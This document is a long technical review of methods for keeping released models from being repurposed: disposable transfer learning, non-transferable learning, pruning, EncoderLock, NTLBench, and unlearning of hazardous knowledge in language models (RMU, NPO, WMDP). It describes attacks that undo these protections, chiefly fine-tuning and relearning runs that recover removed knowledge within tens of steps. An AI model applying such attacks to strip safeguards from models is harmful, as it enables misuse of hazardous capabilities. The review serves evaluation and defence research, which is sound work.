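In their main experiment, Koh and colleagues applied each of the four losses to the earlier model, which had been transferred from CIFAR-100 to 1% of CIFAR-10. They then fine-tuned each resulting model on 10% of CIFAR-100, 10% of STL-10, and 1% of SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The supplement lists all the accuracies, including those of a network that starts from random weights.

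| Starting weights | Intended task | Then CIFAR-100 | Then STL-10 | Then SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted, no disposal | 70.93% | 68.10% | 65.25% | 61.97% |
| Random labels | 69.00% | 53.94% | 62.25% | 65.98% |
| Uniform outputs | 71.41% | 55.06% | 64.08% | 69.63% |
| Gradient ascent | 71.17% | 60.92% | 65.16% | 71.10% |
| Gradient collision | 68.96% | 43.57% | 57.78% | 55.87% |
| Random weights | 8.53% | 25.75% | 39.58% | 22.40% |

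Gradient collision reduced performance on the intended task from 70.93% to 68.96% and cut recovery of the source task by 24.53 points. Random labels is the fairest comparison because the two models perform almost equally on the intended task, and gradient collision held recovery about ten points lower. On house numbers, all three baselines produced a better starting point than the model that had undergone no disposal. Only gradient collision reduced accuracy there.

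The last row shows the from-scratch ceiling, a network trained only on the intended task. The gradient-collision model is still far above it in every column, including CIFAR-100, where the from-scratch network reached 27.67%, about 16 points lower. This somewhat weakens Koh and colleagues' description of the gradient-collision model as behaving relatively like one that never saw the source data.

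One way to see how much the method achieves is to ask what share of the adapter's head start it removes:

share removed = (accuracy without disposal − accuracy with disposal) ÷ (accuracy without disposal − accuracy from random weights)

For CIFAR-100 in the main experiment, this ratio is 24.53 ÷ 42.35, or 58%. It can also be calculated for the other two pairs of datasets that Koh and colleagues tried. The second pair used STL-10 as the intended task. The third used TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories, as the source and a tenth of CIFAR-100 as the intended task.

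| Source → intended task | Relearning the source | Learning other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 58% | STL-10 29%, SVHN 15% |
| CIFAR-100 → STL-10 | 54% | CIFAR-10 30%, SVHN 11% |
| TinyImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 53% | STL-10 15%, CIFAR-10 19% |

Gradient collision removed a little over half of the head start for relearning the source task, but between a tenth and a third of the head start for learning anything else. The other tasks matter more for the property motive, because relearning the source task is the least likely kind of piggybacking. A competitor who wants to build a bird classifier has pictures of birds, but is unlikely to have a tenth of the company's private collection, which is valuable because nobody else has it.

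The difference may come from the disposal loss, which makes gradients from source photographs with source labels collide. Someone adapting the model to birds attaches a new last layer and trains on new pictures, which produces gradients the company never trained against.

In the other two experiments, performance on the intended task fell only slightly, by 1.92 and 1.64 points. Gradient collision's lead over simpler methods did not hold up as well. With TinyImageNet as the source, the gradient-collision model recovered to 26.40% on source data, less than one point below the gradient-ascent model's 27.20%. TinyImageNet was the larger and harder of the two source datasets, so this is a discouraging sign for scaling the method up.

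The accuracy tables have no error bars, and modest changes to the training settings seem to affect accuracy. A randomly initialised network trained on 1% of CIFAR-10 reached 35.12% in the second experiment and 30.72% in the third, which used somewhat different settings. That gap is about as large as some of the reported reductions for other tasks, including the 4.19 points for SVHN in the second experiment. The reductions of 20 points or more are much more reliable.

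### Traces of individual photographs

Koh and colleagues also tried membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular photograph was in the training set. Before disposal, four attacks that use the model's internals had an average accuracy of 64.84%, where guessing would give 50%. Average accuracy fell to 50.44% after gradient collision and to between 50.80% and 52.40% after the three baselines. The methods differed most under an attack that uses the network's intermediate features and gradients. Its accuracy was 56.93% against gradient ascent, 50.52% against gradient collision and 50.46% against a network with random weights.

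By this measure, gradient collision left no detectable trace of individual photographs. That would matter if the private collection showed identifiable people, but it is little evidence of whether the features are still useful to a competitor. The random-label model passed nearly as well, at 50.80%, and then relearned the source task to 53.94%. Features come from what thousands of photographs have in common, so they can survive after the evidence of any single photograph has gone, which is the difference between untraining and unlearning.

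### The price of pushing harder

A company that finds 43.57% too high can raise λ. When Koh and colleagues did so, piggyback accuracy fell further, but so did accuracy on the intended task. Gradient collision gave the best trade-off of the four losses across the range of λ. With the simpler losses, accuracy on the intended task collapsed while piggyback accuracy was still high.

Some conflict is hard to avoid when both tasks use the same features. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) measured the cosine similarity between the gradients for data to forget and data to keep, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. It was 0.999 in an ordinary ResNet, so any training step that hurt performance on one set of data would hurt performance on the other almost equally. It was 0.426 in a network that had "grokked", meaning that it was trained long after it had fitted its training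 data, until it abruptly got better at new data. Koh and colleagues' source and intended tasks come from different datasets, so the cosine similarity of their gradients is probably below 0.999, but nobody seems to have measured it.

The supplement covers the extreme case in which CIFAR-100 is both the source task and the intended task, so the network has to learn it while its gradients conflict.

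| λ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Curvature of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 76.13% | 66.2 |
| 0.10 | 100% | 72.18% | 226.2 |
| 0.15 | 100% | 71.12% | 314.4 |

The network still fitted every training picture but did worse on new ones. One would expect this if learning about one picture no longer helped with the next, since the network would then have to memorise each one separately.

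The last column gives the trace of the Hessian, which measures how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. This curvature can affect how long the protection lasts. The collision loss controls gradients only at the released weights, and it relies on an approximation that describes one small step from them. Where the loss curves sharply, gradients change quickly during training, so gradients that collide at the first step may stop colliding many steps later. The adapter in these experiments trained for 30 passes over the data, and its recovery to 43.57% shows that the collisions did not prevent learning over that much training.

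The supplement also describes a more drastic approach. Koh and colleagues trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the adapted network instead of cleaning the adapted network itself. This protected the source knowledge very well. When retrained on a tenth of CIFAR-100, the new network reached only about 29%, close to the 25.75% reached from random weights. But it scored only 39.10% on the intended task, about four points better than a network trained from scratch on the 500 pictures, so the company would have little reason to publish it.

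### What nobody has tested

All of these results come from ResNet-18 and thumbnail-sized images, and the largest source dataset had 100,000 images. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests in larger, more realistic settings. They also consider summing the retaining and unlearning losses a crude way to combine them.

The test also assumed a weak adapter. The piggybacker followed essentially one recipe, with a single optimiser and starting learning rate for each task, and did not try to counter the disposal. Deng and colleagues, by contrast, tested SOPHON against three fine-tuning methods and five optimisers, with various learning rates and batch sizes. Work on *model locking*, a more recent name for making weights resistant to fine-tuning, sets a stricter standard. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows exactly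 how the defence works and lacks only some private information used to build it. This follows a principle that Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883. Nobody knows how well gradient collision would work under that assumption. One adapter recovered the 43.57% in one routine attempt, and a more determined one could presumably recover more.

The protection also weakens as the piggybacker gets more data, although the methods ranked the same on source data whatever share of CIFAR-100 the piggybacker had. A single accuracy at 10% can't show how much data it takes to overcome the protection. *Non-transferable Pruning* (2024) offers a better measure, the area under a curve that plots performance against the number of training examples. A leaf company could use such a curve to see how many pictures a competitor would need before the protected weights were as useful as unprotected ones. Koh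 and colleagues plotted similar curves but tuned and compared their methods mainly at one amount of data.

No replication or direct follow-up appears to have been published between 2024 and late 2026, so the evidence for gradient collision is still what its inventors reported in 2023. The survey of non-transferable learning by Hong and colleagues omits disposable transfer learning from both its table of methods and its benchmark. *Learning to Unlearn for Robust Machine Unlearning* (Huang, Foo and Liu, 2024) cites it only in a list of work on special settings.

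The most similar later work is *Source Models Leak What They Shouldn't* (Devalapally, Jain and colleagues, 2026), though its related work section does not discuss the earlier method. It starts from a similar observation, that when a developer adapts an image model to a new setting, the model still recognises categories that the new setting doesn't contain. The paper's example is a land-use model that has learned to spot airports in one country and can still do so after its owner adapts it to another, where airports are sensitive.

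Devalapally and colleagues erase unwanted categories during adaptation, without access to the original pictures. Their method first generates an artificial image that the model confidently assigns to the unwanted category. It then trains the model to stop doing so while continuing the adaptation, and adjusts the image again to find any remaining recognition. They report that the result matches a model retrained without the category. Their goal is narrower than Koh and colleagues' because the developer must say which categories to remove, or at least how many, and the leaf company can't do either.

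## How can a model be kept from working in a named domain?

Non-transferable learning trains a model to do well on one kind of data and badly on another. It suits a developer who can name the use they want to prevent. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Non-Transferable Learning*, an ICLR 2022 paper. They give the example of a company that trains a recommendation system on data from adults and wants it to be useless for teenagers.

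In this work, a domain is a body of data with a common origin or appearance. The intended and restricted domains usually share the same labels, so an ordinary model trained on one can be used on the other without a new last layer. Wang and colleagues' main tests use five collections of the digits 0 to 9, including MNIST (handwriting on a plain background), MNIST-M (the same handwriting on varied backgrounds) and SVHN. An ordinary network trained on MNIST-M correctly recognises 97.0% of MNIST digits, although it never trained on them. If MNIST is the restricted domain, non-transferable learning must reduce this accuracy to about 10%, the rate for guessing, while the network continues to recognise MNIST-M digits.

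### The loss and its two penalties

The basic recipe, in Hong and colleagues' summary, subtracts one error from another:

total loss = error on the intended domain − λ × error on the restricted domain

Training lowers the total, so it lowers the first error and raises the second. The number λ sets how much the second one counts.

Wang and colleagues raise the restricted error by pushing the model's outputs away from the true labels. They saw that this might change only the final classifier and leave the features as they were, in which case someone with a few labelled examples could easily repair it. This is the last-layer problem that Koh and colleagues later found in disposable transfer learning. So Wang and colleagues added a second penalty, which pushes the features of the two domains apart. It uses a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

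distance = closeness within the intended domain + closeness within the restricted domain − 2 × closeness across the two

Each closeness is an average over pairs of pictures. The closeness of two pictures with features z and z′ is e^(−‖z − z′‖²), which equals 1 when the features are identical and falls towards 0 as they separate. If the two domains overlap completely, all three averages might be 0.6, and the distance is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0. If training moves the restricted domain's features far from the other domain's, the last term falls to almost 0 and the distance rises to almost 1.2.

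The full loss multiplies the two penalties together:

total loss = intended error − min(1, 0.1 × restricted error × D), where D = min(1, 0.1 × distance)

Wang and colleagues used the values 0.1 and 1. Because of the multiplication, a large restricted error is not rewarded while the two sets of features still coincide. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025) reports that the network usually sends restricted pictures to a separate cluster, far from the intended ones in both its features and its outputs.

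Wang and colleagues justify the second penalty with information theory. Write I(a; b) for how much knowing a reveals about b, and let x be the picture, y its label, z its features and n the domain it came from. They prove that

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(z; y | n)

Good features normally ignore the domain, but here the developer wants them to depend on it, so the mutual information I(z; n) between the features z and the domain n should be large. Making the features less informative about the label raises the upper bound on I(z; n) but does not guarantee that I(z; n) itself increases, so Wang and colleagues also directly push the features from different domains apart.

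The method worked well on the model as released. Across the twenty pairs of digit collections, accuracy on the restricted domain fell to between 6.8% and 19.1%, while accuracy on the intended domain fell by only one or two points. For the pair above, MNIST accuracy fell from 97.0% to 11.7%.

### Why maximising an error can go wrong

In ordinary training, the network stops changing by itself as the probability p that it assigns to the correct label approaches 1. This is because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that label's score (the number the network computes just before turning scores into probabilities) is p − 1, which shrinks to zero.

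When training maximises the same loss, p heads for 0 and the gradient approaches −1, its full strength. As in gradient ascent, the loss has no upper limit, rising from 4.6 at p = 0.01 to 9.2 at p = 0.0001. Training can therefore always lower the total loss by making the network more confidently wrong on the restricted domain. Because both domains share the same weights, these updates can overwhelm those for the intended task. Wang and colleagues prevent this by capping the term at 1, where its gradient becomes zero. But such a cap needs careful tuning, according to *Non-transferable Pruning*, which uses a similar one.

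Later methods replace the endless maximisation with a wrong but fixed goal, which training can reach. Hong and colleagues describe several, such as training the model to answer with the next label along, so that it labels every 3 as a 4. SOPHON, Deng and colleagues' defence, either rewards any label except the correct one or trains the model to give all labels equal probability. For image generators, it trains the model to output zeros. Hong and colleagues find that fixed goals always converge better.

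A training goal that is easy to reach can also be easy to undo. If a model turns every 3 into a 4, anyone who notices the pattern can subtract one, as with a longer version of the label swap that Henderson and colleagues guarded against. If the model instead gives every answer equal probability, its output reveals nothing about the right one, but Koh and colleagues' uniform-output baseline showed that much information can remain in the underlying features.

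### When only the intended domain is known

Sometimes the developer can't name the restricted domain or has no data from it. For these cases, Wang and colleagues use data from the intended domain to simulate other domains, which they treat as restricted. They train a generator to produce pictures like the real ones, then push the features of its pictures away from those of the real pictures by five set distances in four directions. A second part of the loss keeps each generated digit recognisable, so an 8 can still be read as an 8 in a strange style. Other methods in Hong and colleagues' survey instead blur or sharpen real pictures, or partly invert their colours.

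This version of the method is less reliable. On most digit pairs it did about as well as training on the real restricted domain, but a network trained on synthetic digits still correctly classified 39.2% of MNIST, down from 60.4%. It also leaves users with a model trained to fail on anything slightly unfamiliar. Hong and colleagues report that two of the main methods cause large drops in accuracy on mildly altered pictures from the intended domain, and photographs from a farmer's phone are likely to differ from the training pictures in a similar way.

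This version needs no list of forbidden tasks, but its training does not address the leaf company's problem of a competitor who attaches a new last layer and starts training the network on birds. The simulated domains contain the same categories in a different style, so they would teach the network to fail on leaves photographed under odd lighting.

### Pruning the weights a restricted domain needs

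*Non-transferable Pruning* (presented at ECCV 2024) assumes a stronger adapter, who has the whole network, some labelled restricted data and enough computing power to retrain every weight. It argues that adjusting the weights is not enough against this adapter, and that the developer should delete some by pruning, which means setting them to zero and is usually done to make a network smaller. In a preliminary test, heavily pruned networks were worse starting points for other tasks than unpruned ones, although lightly pruned networks were sometimes better.

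Their loss adds a new penalty to the two errors. The restricted error can be high because the network muddles the categories together, or because it tells them apart perfectly well and gives each the wrong name. Fine-tuning easily fixes wrong names. The new penalty is therefore a ratio:

spread between the categories' average features ÷ spread within each category

Lowering this ratio makes the restricted domain's categories overlap, while the feature distance in Wang and colleagues' loss mainly moves the whole domain.

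The pruning uses two copies of the weights. The first copy trains on the loss, with a penalty for differing from the second. The second copy then takes the first copy's values, with every weight moved slightly towards zero so that the smallest become exactly zero. A running record of the differences between the copies pulls them together over many rounds. By default, pruning stops when the loss settles or 99% of the weights are zero.

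The score is the area between two curves of accuracy against the amount of restricted data, one for the released network and one for a network that starts from random weights. A positive score means that the released weights still help. Zero means that they help no more than random weights, which is the most protection the developer can get. A negative score means no further protection, because an attacker can start from random weights instead.

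Pruning scored −0.54 on average. On twenty digit pairs with one network design, its score was negative for sixteen. Wang and colleagues' method and a later one called CUTI-domain scored between 0.16 and 2.12 on all twenty, so their weights were still useful despite near-chance accuracy at release. Pruning failed most clearly between SVHN and the synthetic digits, with scores of about 0.5 in both directions. The two datasets look alike, so it is hard to remove a network's ability to recognise one without damaging its ability to recognise the other.

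Larger images were harder. These came from two ten-category subsets of ImageNet: ImageNette, whose categories are easy to tell apart, and ImageWoof, which consists of dog breeds.

| Intended domain | Intended accuracy, before → after pruning | Restricted accuracy after pruning | Accuracy of a model trained for the restricted domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 83.3% → 81.7% | 43.7% | 64.8% |
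| ImageWoof | 64.8% → 58.6% | 68.7% | 83.3% |

In the second case, the network lost six points on dog breeds and still classified about two thirds of the restricted pictures correctly. The method was also less effective on networks trained on unlabelled pictures, as DINOv3 and many other general-purpose image models are. In some of the networks trained this way, the restricted categories still formed visible clusters.

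### Locking an encoder

An encoder is the part of a network that turns a picture into features. Many people adapt one by probing, which takes little compute because they leave the encoder unchanged and train only a new classifier on top. *Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes EncoderLock, a defence against probing presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. EncoderLock is meant to make every new classifier fail on restricted data, whatever the classifier's design, while changing as few of the encoder's weights as possible.

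EncoderLock first looks for weights that matter to the restricted domain and not to the intended one. It gives each weight a score:

score = size of the restricted error's gradient ÷ size of the intended error's gradient

In each round it picks the hundred weights with the highest scores and adds them to the set it is allowed to change. It then trains that set on

total loss = intended error + log(1 + 1,000 × intended error ÷ restricted error)

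This also keeps training from pushing the restricted error up without limit. With an intended error of 0.1, the second term is about 3.9 when the restricted error is 2, about 1.8 when it is 20 and about 0.4 when it is 200. The term can never go below zero, so raising the restricted error further brings less and less benefit.

At the end of each round, EncoderLock trains a new classifier from random weights on the restricted data. If the classifier still does well, another round begins. Without this step, the encoder might learn to defeat only one particular classifier.

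On the digit collections, accuracy on the restricted domains with a new classifier fell by an average of 64% to 86% of its original value, depending on the network and the intended domain. Accuracy on the intended domain fell by at most 3.5 points, and the method changed less than 0.08% of the weights on average. With MNIST as the intended domain, accuracy on USPS, a set of digits from envelopes, fell from 96.35% to 8.47%. None of the 16 classifier designs tested, which had up to four layers, exceeded 17.89%. The method was again less effective when the domains were similar, and an encoder intended for synthetic digits still supported 41.42% accuracy on SVHN.

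Ding and colleagues also consider developers who have little or no restricted data, which matters for misuse because collecting dangerous material may itself be a problem. If the developer has only unlabelled restricted pictures, EncoderLock makes the encoder worse at telling them apart. If the developer has only a description of the restricted domain, EncoderLock uses GPT-4 to write prompts for an image generator and trains on the generated pictures. When two prompts produce similar pictures, GPT-4 rewrites them to add variety. They tested this on an ImageNette encoder, aiming to make it useless for recognising military vehicles.

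| What the developer has | Intended accuracy | Restricted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 96.59% | 60.55% |
| Labelled pictures | 94.17% | 11.48% |
| Unlabelled pictures | 93.43% | 18.34% |
| A description, with rewritten prompts | 92.86% | 23.69% |

Rewriting the prompts made a large difference. GPT-4's first prompts lowered accuracy in the restricted domain only to 38.61%, and prompts written by people lowered it only to 41.81%. All versions also worsened the encoder's performance on pictures of guns from a video game, which they were not designed to restrict, but had much less effect on ordinary cars and animals. The encoder seems to have stopped using gun barrels as a visual feature.

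These results carry over poorly to open-weight models. Ding and colleagues assume that whoever adapts the model can't see or change the encoder, which is true when a company runs the encoder on its own servers. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the encoder too, and the experiments don't cover that.

In their comparison with older methods, they plotted the features of a network protected with Wang and colleagues' loss. The restricted domain had moved away from the intended one, but its categories still formed separate groups. Someone who has the published weights therefore only needs to train a new classifier to learn where those groups have moved.

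### What NTLBench found

Only three of the eleven papers on these methods in Hong and colleagues' table checked whether fine-tuning on restricted data would undo the method. Hong and colleagues built NTLBench to test the methods under the same conditions. It covers five methods, nine datasets and fifteen attacks, which differ mainly in the data available to the person adapting the model.

The five methods are Wang and colleagues' original method, CUTI-domain, its successor CUPI-domain, H-NTL and SOPHON. CUTI-domain and CUPI-domain maximise the model's error in the restricted domain. H-NTL separates a picture's content from its style and trains the model to answer from style alone in the restricted domain. SOPHON simulates fine-tuning on restricted data during training and is the only one of the five designed to withstand such fine-tuning.

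Without protection, a network averaged 83.0% on the intended domain and 43.0% on the restricted one across the nine datasets. Protection lowered the average intended accuracy to between 69.6% (CUPI-domain) and 79.0% (H-NTL), with some complete failures on individual datasets. On DomainNet, a large and varied collection, an unprotected network scored 45.6% on the intended domain and only 9.9% on the restricted one, so there was little to prevent. CUPI-domain reduced the restricted score to 0.3%, but it also reduced the intended score to 0.8%, too low for the model to be worth releasing.

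Hong and colleagues ran the attacks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, matched so that both had the same ten categories. The adapter had a tenth of the training data. For each method, the table gives the result of the attack that recovered the most, with accuracy on the intended domain first and on the restricted domain second.

| Method | At release | After fine-tuning on labelled restricted data | After adaptation on unlabelled restricted data |
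|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 88.2% / 65.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | 83.9% / 9.9% | 23.9% / 37.8% | 71.5% / 52.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 85.1% / 10.7% | 13.3% / 15.9% | 76.1% / 63.8% |
| H-NTL | 87.2% / 9.9% | 84.7% / 53.3% | 85.0% / 42.1% |
| SOPHON | 69.5% / 24.8% | 68.0% / 72.9% | 64.8% / 56.7% |
| CUPI-domain | 86.0% / 11.3% | 51.9% / 58.4% | 82.4% / 43.6% |

Every method failed against at least one of these attacks. Hong and colleagues also found that an adapter can recover much of the model's performance in the restricted domain without any data from that domain.

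SOPHON did worst against labelled data, the threat it was built for, and ended up above the 65.7% that an unprotected network scored without fine-tuning. The benchmark may be unfair to SOPHON, because Hong and colleagues trained each method for at most 50 passes over the data and say that SOPHON needs an extremely large number. Its weak results at release suggest that it had not been trained for long enough.

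### Does a wrecked model count as protected?

After fine-tuning on labelled data, the CUTI-domain network scored 15.9% on the restricted domain and 13.3% on the intended one, both close to guessing. Whoever adapted the model without permission would have ruined it and gained almost nothing. A developer could reasonably call that a success, and it resembles what Henderson and colleagues meant by a self-destructing model. Legitimate users might not notice the restriction, because the same network kept 84% to 85% on the intended domain after routine fine-tuning on pictures from that domain. An unauthorised user would do better to train a new network. Koh and colleagues' from-scratch network, though of a different design, did more than twice as well on a tenth of STL-10.

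The last column of the table undermines this reading. With the same amount of restricted data and no labels, a different training method brought the CUTI-domain network to 63.8%, within two points of the unprotected network, and it kept most of its accuracy on the intended domain. So the knowledge was still in the weights, and the collapse came from the way the first adapter trained. *Non-transferable Pruning* reports a similar result with digits. A CUTI-domain network fine-tuned on a tenth of the restricted data reached between 56% and 96%, depending on one training setting. A collapse under a few standard training methods is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an adapter who can try others.

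Whether the intended task survives is also a poor test when the person adapting the model doesn't need that task, as is often the case. Li and colleagues' condition that the model stay generally competent makes sense for language models, where a dangerous skill draws on the model's other abilities. But someone who wants an image classifier for tanks doesn't care whether it can still recognise leaves. In Wang and colleagues' network, that person would care only about the rise from 9.9% to 37.8% on the restricted domain, not the fall from 83.9% to 23.9% on the intended task.

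NTLBench's summary score barely distinguishes a wrecked network from a fully recovered one. It averages intended accuracy with 100% minus restricted accuracy. After labelled fine-tuning, the wrecked CUTI-domain network scores 48.7% and the fully recovered SOPHON network scores 47.6%. A more informative measure would be restricted accuracy alone, for the best of many attempts, reported next to the accuracy of a network trained from scratch on the same data. Hong and colleagues' table of attacks lacks this baseline, so it can't show how much of the adapter's head start each method removed.

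### Newer work

No method published by late 2026 appears to have withstood all of NTLBench's attacks. In *Adaptive Bayesian Early-Exit Networks for Efficient Non-Transferable Learning*, Luan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that current methods are slow because they have to retrain the main body of the network, and that using one body for both domains makes the goals for the two domains conflict when they share categories. They propose an early-exit network, which can give its answer at an intermediate layer without running the rest. Their stated aims are to improve efficiency and address this conflict, and a method could do both yet leave the protection easy to remove by fine-tuning.

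*Patronus* (2025), a defence for text-to-image models, notes that research on resisting fine-tuning has concentrated on simple classification and doesn't transfer readily to image generators, which have several interacting parts and far more pretraining knowledge.

*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) tries to make a language model hard to fine-tune without permission for any purpose, rather than only in a named domain. Early in pretraining, the developer selects a small part of the network and trains only that part from then on. The published file contains all the weights but doesn't reveal which ones belong to that part, though the developer can tell authorised users. Anyone else has to update all the weights at once, which makes training unstable. The paper reports competitive performance before fine-tuning and consistently smaller gains from unauthorised fine-tuning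 across a range of language benchmarks. This method is much too broad for preventing misuse, but it is close to what the leaf company wanted.

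## Why does unlearning in language models come undone so quickly?

Research on removing dangerous knowledge from language models has mostly used unlearning. Unlearning can lower a model's score on a standard test of hazardous biology almost to chance, but a few dozen steps of fine-tuning bring it back up. This happens partly because the common methods hide much of the knowledge but leave it in the weights, and partly because a model can learn a subject quickly even when its weights contain no knowledge of it.

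A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the answer's tokens. If an answer has four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the answer has a probability of 0.0625. Training lowers the negative logarithm of this product, which is the sum of the tokens' cross-entropy losses, the same loss used to train image classifiers.

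### Suppress and preserve

Li, Wang and colleagues, who proposed gradient sealing, write most unlearning methods in one general form:

total loss = suppression loss on the forget set + λ × preservation loss on the retain set

A developer worried about pathogens might use virology papers as the forget set and ordinary encyclopedia articles as the retain set. Unlearning methods differ mainly in what they suppress.

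Gradient ascent works as it does in image classifiers. It makes the forbidden answers themselves less probable, and its loss is again unbounded. A version called GradDiff adds a loss term meant to preserve performance on the retain set.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, slows down as it succeeds. For one forbidden answer, its loss is

NPO loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

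Here p is the current model's probability of giving the answer, p₀ is the original model's, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2p^β ÷ (p^β + p₀^β). With β = 1, this multiplier starts at 1 and falls to about 0.02 once the answer's probability is a hundredth of its original value. NPO therefore makes smaller updates than gradient ascent for answers it has already suppressed.

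Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) ignores the answers and acts on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, draw a random list of numbers u, scale it to length 1 and keep it fixed throughout training. They then train one layer on two losses:

forget loss = average over forbidden tokens of ‖h − c × u‖²

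retain loss = average over ordinary tokens of ‖h − h₀‖²

The total is the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, where h is the layer's current activation for a token, h₀ is the activation in a frozen copy of the original model, and c and α are numbers the developer sets. Training pushes the activations on forbidden text towards the same large, meaningless vector, whatever the text is about, while holding the activations on ordinary text where they were. Li, Pan and colleagues' experiments suggest that later layers process such large activations poorly. The resulting model produces gibberish on hazardous topics.

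RMU changes the weights of only three layers, the chosen layer and the two before it. The other layers are unchanged, so whatever they store about the forbidden subject is still in the published file.

### The WMDP benchmark

Li, Pan and colleagues introduced RMU together with a test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000.

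The questions are a proxy because a public list of dangerous questions would help attackers. They cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, lies close to it or forms one component of it. To check that the proxy works, the team also tested models on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

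A high score doesn't mean a model can help someone build a weapon, since that also takes planning and troubleshooting. Li, Pan and colleagues consider a low score more informative, because a model that lacks the facts probably can't help much.

RMU did well on this test. On Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, it reduced the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. The score on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Three older unlearning methods reduced the biology and cybersecurity scores less and the MMLU score more, and two of them left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

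The knowledge also seemed hard to extract. Simple classifiers that the team trained to read the answers from the model's activations did only slightly better than chance. In a small test on a larger model, an automated search for prompts got the original version to answer hazardous questions in under 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps.

But when the same team fine-tuned an unlearned model on computer-security text, its cybersecurity score recovered. They reported this and said that RMU did not address the risks of published weights. They had designed it for closed models, whose provider can run unlearning last, just before putting the model into service. Much of the later criticism of RMU is about its use on published weights, which the team had already ruled out.

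### How many steps it takes

In February 2026, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues compared how easily unlearned models could recover their performance on WMDP's biology questions. They used models that other researchers had already unlearned and published, so the results can't be due to their own mistakes in implementing a method. They trained each model on 1,020 of the questions and tested it on 255 others.

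Each step used six questions, and a run lasted at most 510 steps, or three passes through the training questions. A run stopped early if accuracy passed 60% or if the model's perplexity doubled. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a doubling means training has broken the model. The team tried five learning rates and repeated every run with three random seeds, which fix the random choices in training. The table shows the average number of steps and the final accuracy for three of the rates.

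| Method | At release | Lowest rate | Rate 5 times higher | Rate 10 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48.2% | 93 (60.7%) | 30 (65.1%) | 20 (62.9%) |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 (60.7%) | 33 (63.5%) | 23 (62.1%) |
| RR | 25.1% | 300 (59.5%) | 33 (60.9%) | 23 (61.0%) |
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 (55.8%) | 40 (62.5%) | 30 (63.4%) |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 510 (46.8%) | 40 (62.9%) | 30 (62.7%) |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | 510 (49.9%) | 63 (60.7%) | 40 (62.9%) |
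| NPO | 28.2% | 510 (50.6%) | 66 (61.3%) | 40 (61.6%) |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | 510 (45.6%) | 73 (60.5%) | 43 (62.6%) |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 510 (44.4%) | 223 (57.4%) | 70 (61.6%) |
| TAR | 29.0% | 510 (30.7%) | 126 (60.9%) | 66 (63.8%) |

Like RMU, RR and RepNoise act on activations. SimNPO and NPO-SAM are variants of NPO, and TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning. The paper gives the starting model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in its results but as Llama-3-8B-Instruct in its appendix. Both are eight-billion-parameter models from Meta.

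At the middle rate, RMU went from 25.9% to 62.5% in 40 steps, or 240 questions. A model that had never undergone unlearning (first row) needed 30 steps to pass 60%, so RMU added only about ten steps and ELM added three. TAR added 96, the most of any method whose runs all reached 60% at that rate.

The accuracies in brackets are weak evidence of which method is better, because the runs stopped soon after passing 60%. With 255 test questions, chance also moves a score by about three points either way.

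### How a test can mislead

At the lowest learning rate tested, TAR's accuracy rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% after 510 steps, or three full passes through the training data. At a rate five times higher, the same model passed 60% in about 126 steps. Testing only at the lowest rate would have made TAR look resistant to retraining. Anyone who adapts a model can choose the learning rate, so the fastest recovery is the relevant measure of resistance.

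Rosati and colleagues found the lower and upper limits of the useful range of rates. Below the lowest rate in the table, no model reached 60% within 510 steps. Above the highest, which was 30 times the lowest, training broke the models. A developer who reports results across this whole range has much less room to pick a flattering rate.

A single seed can mislead in the same way. GradDiff's average of 223 steps at the middle rate has a standard deviation of 248. Those figures fit two runs that recovered in about 80 steps and one that went through all 510 steps without reaching 60%. A developer who ran only the third would have concluded that the method worked.

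Evaluators also need to set the threshold and the budget in advance. An entry of 510 steps means that recovery takes more than 510 steps, which could be 520 or 50,000. RMU had reached 55.8% when its runs at the lowest rate ended, so it was probably close to the threshold, while TAR, at 30.7%, may have been far from it.

Results are also hard to compare because some are reported in training steps and others in training examples. Casper and colleagues reviewed tests by outside researchers up to 2025 and put the best tamper resistance at several hundred steps, while the developers of defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. The gap is real, but part of it may come from the difference in units. Rosati and colleagues' 510 steps used 3,060 examples, so "hundreds of steps" and "thousands of examples" can describe the same run.

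### Does the model still work?

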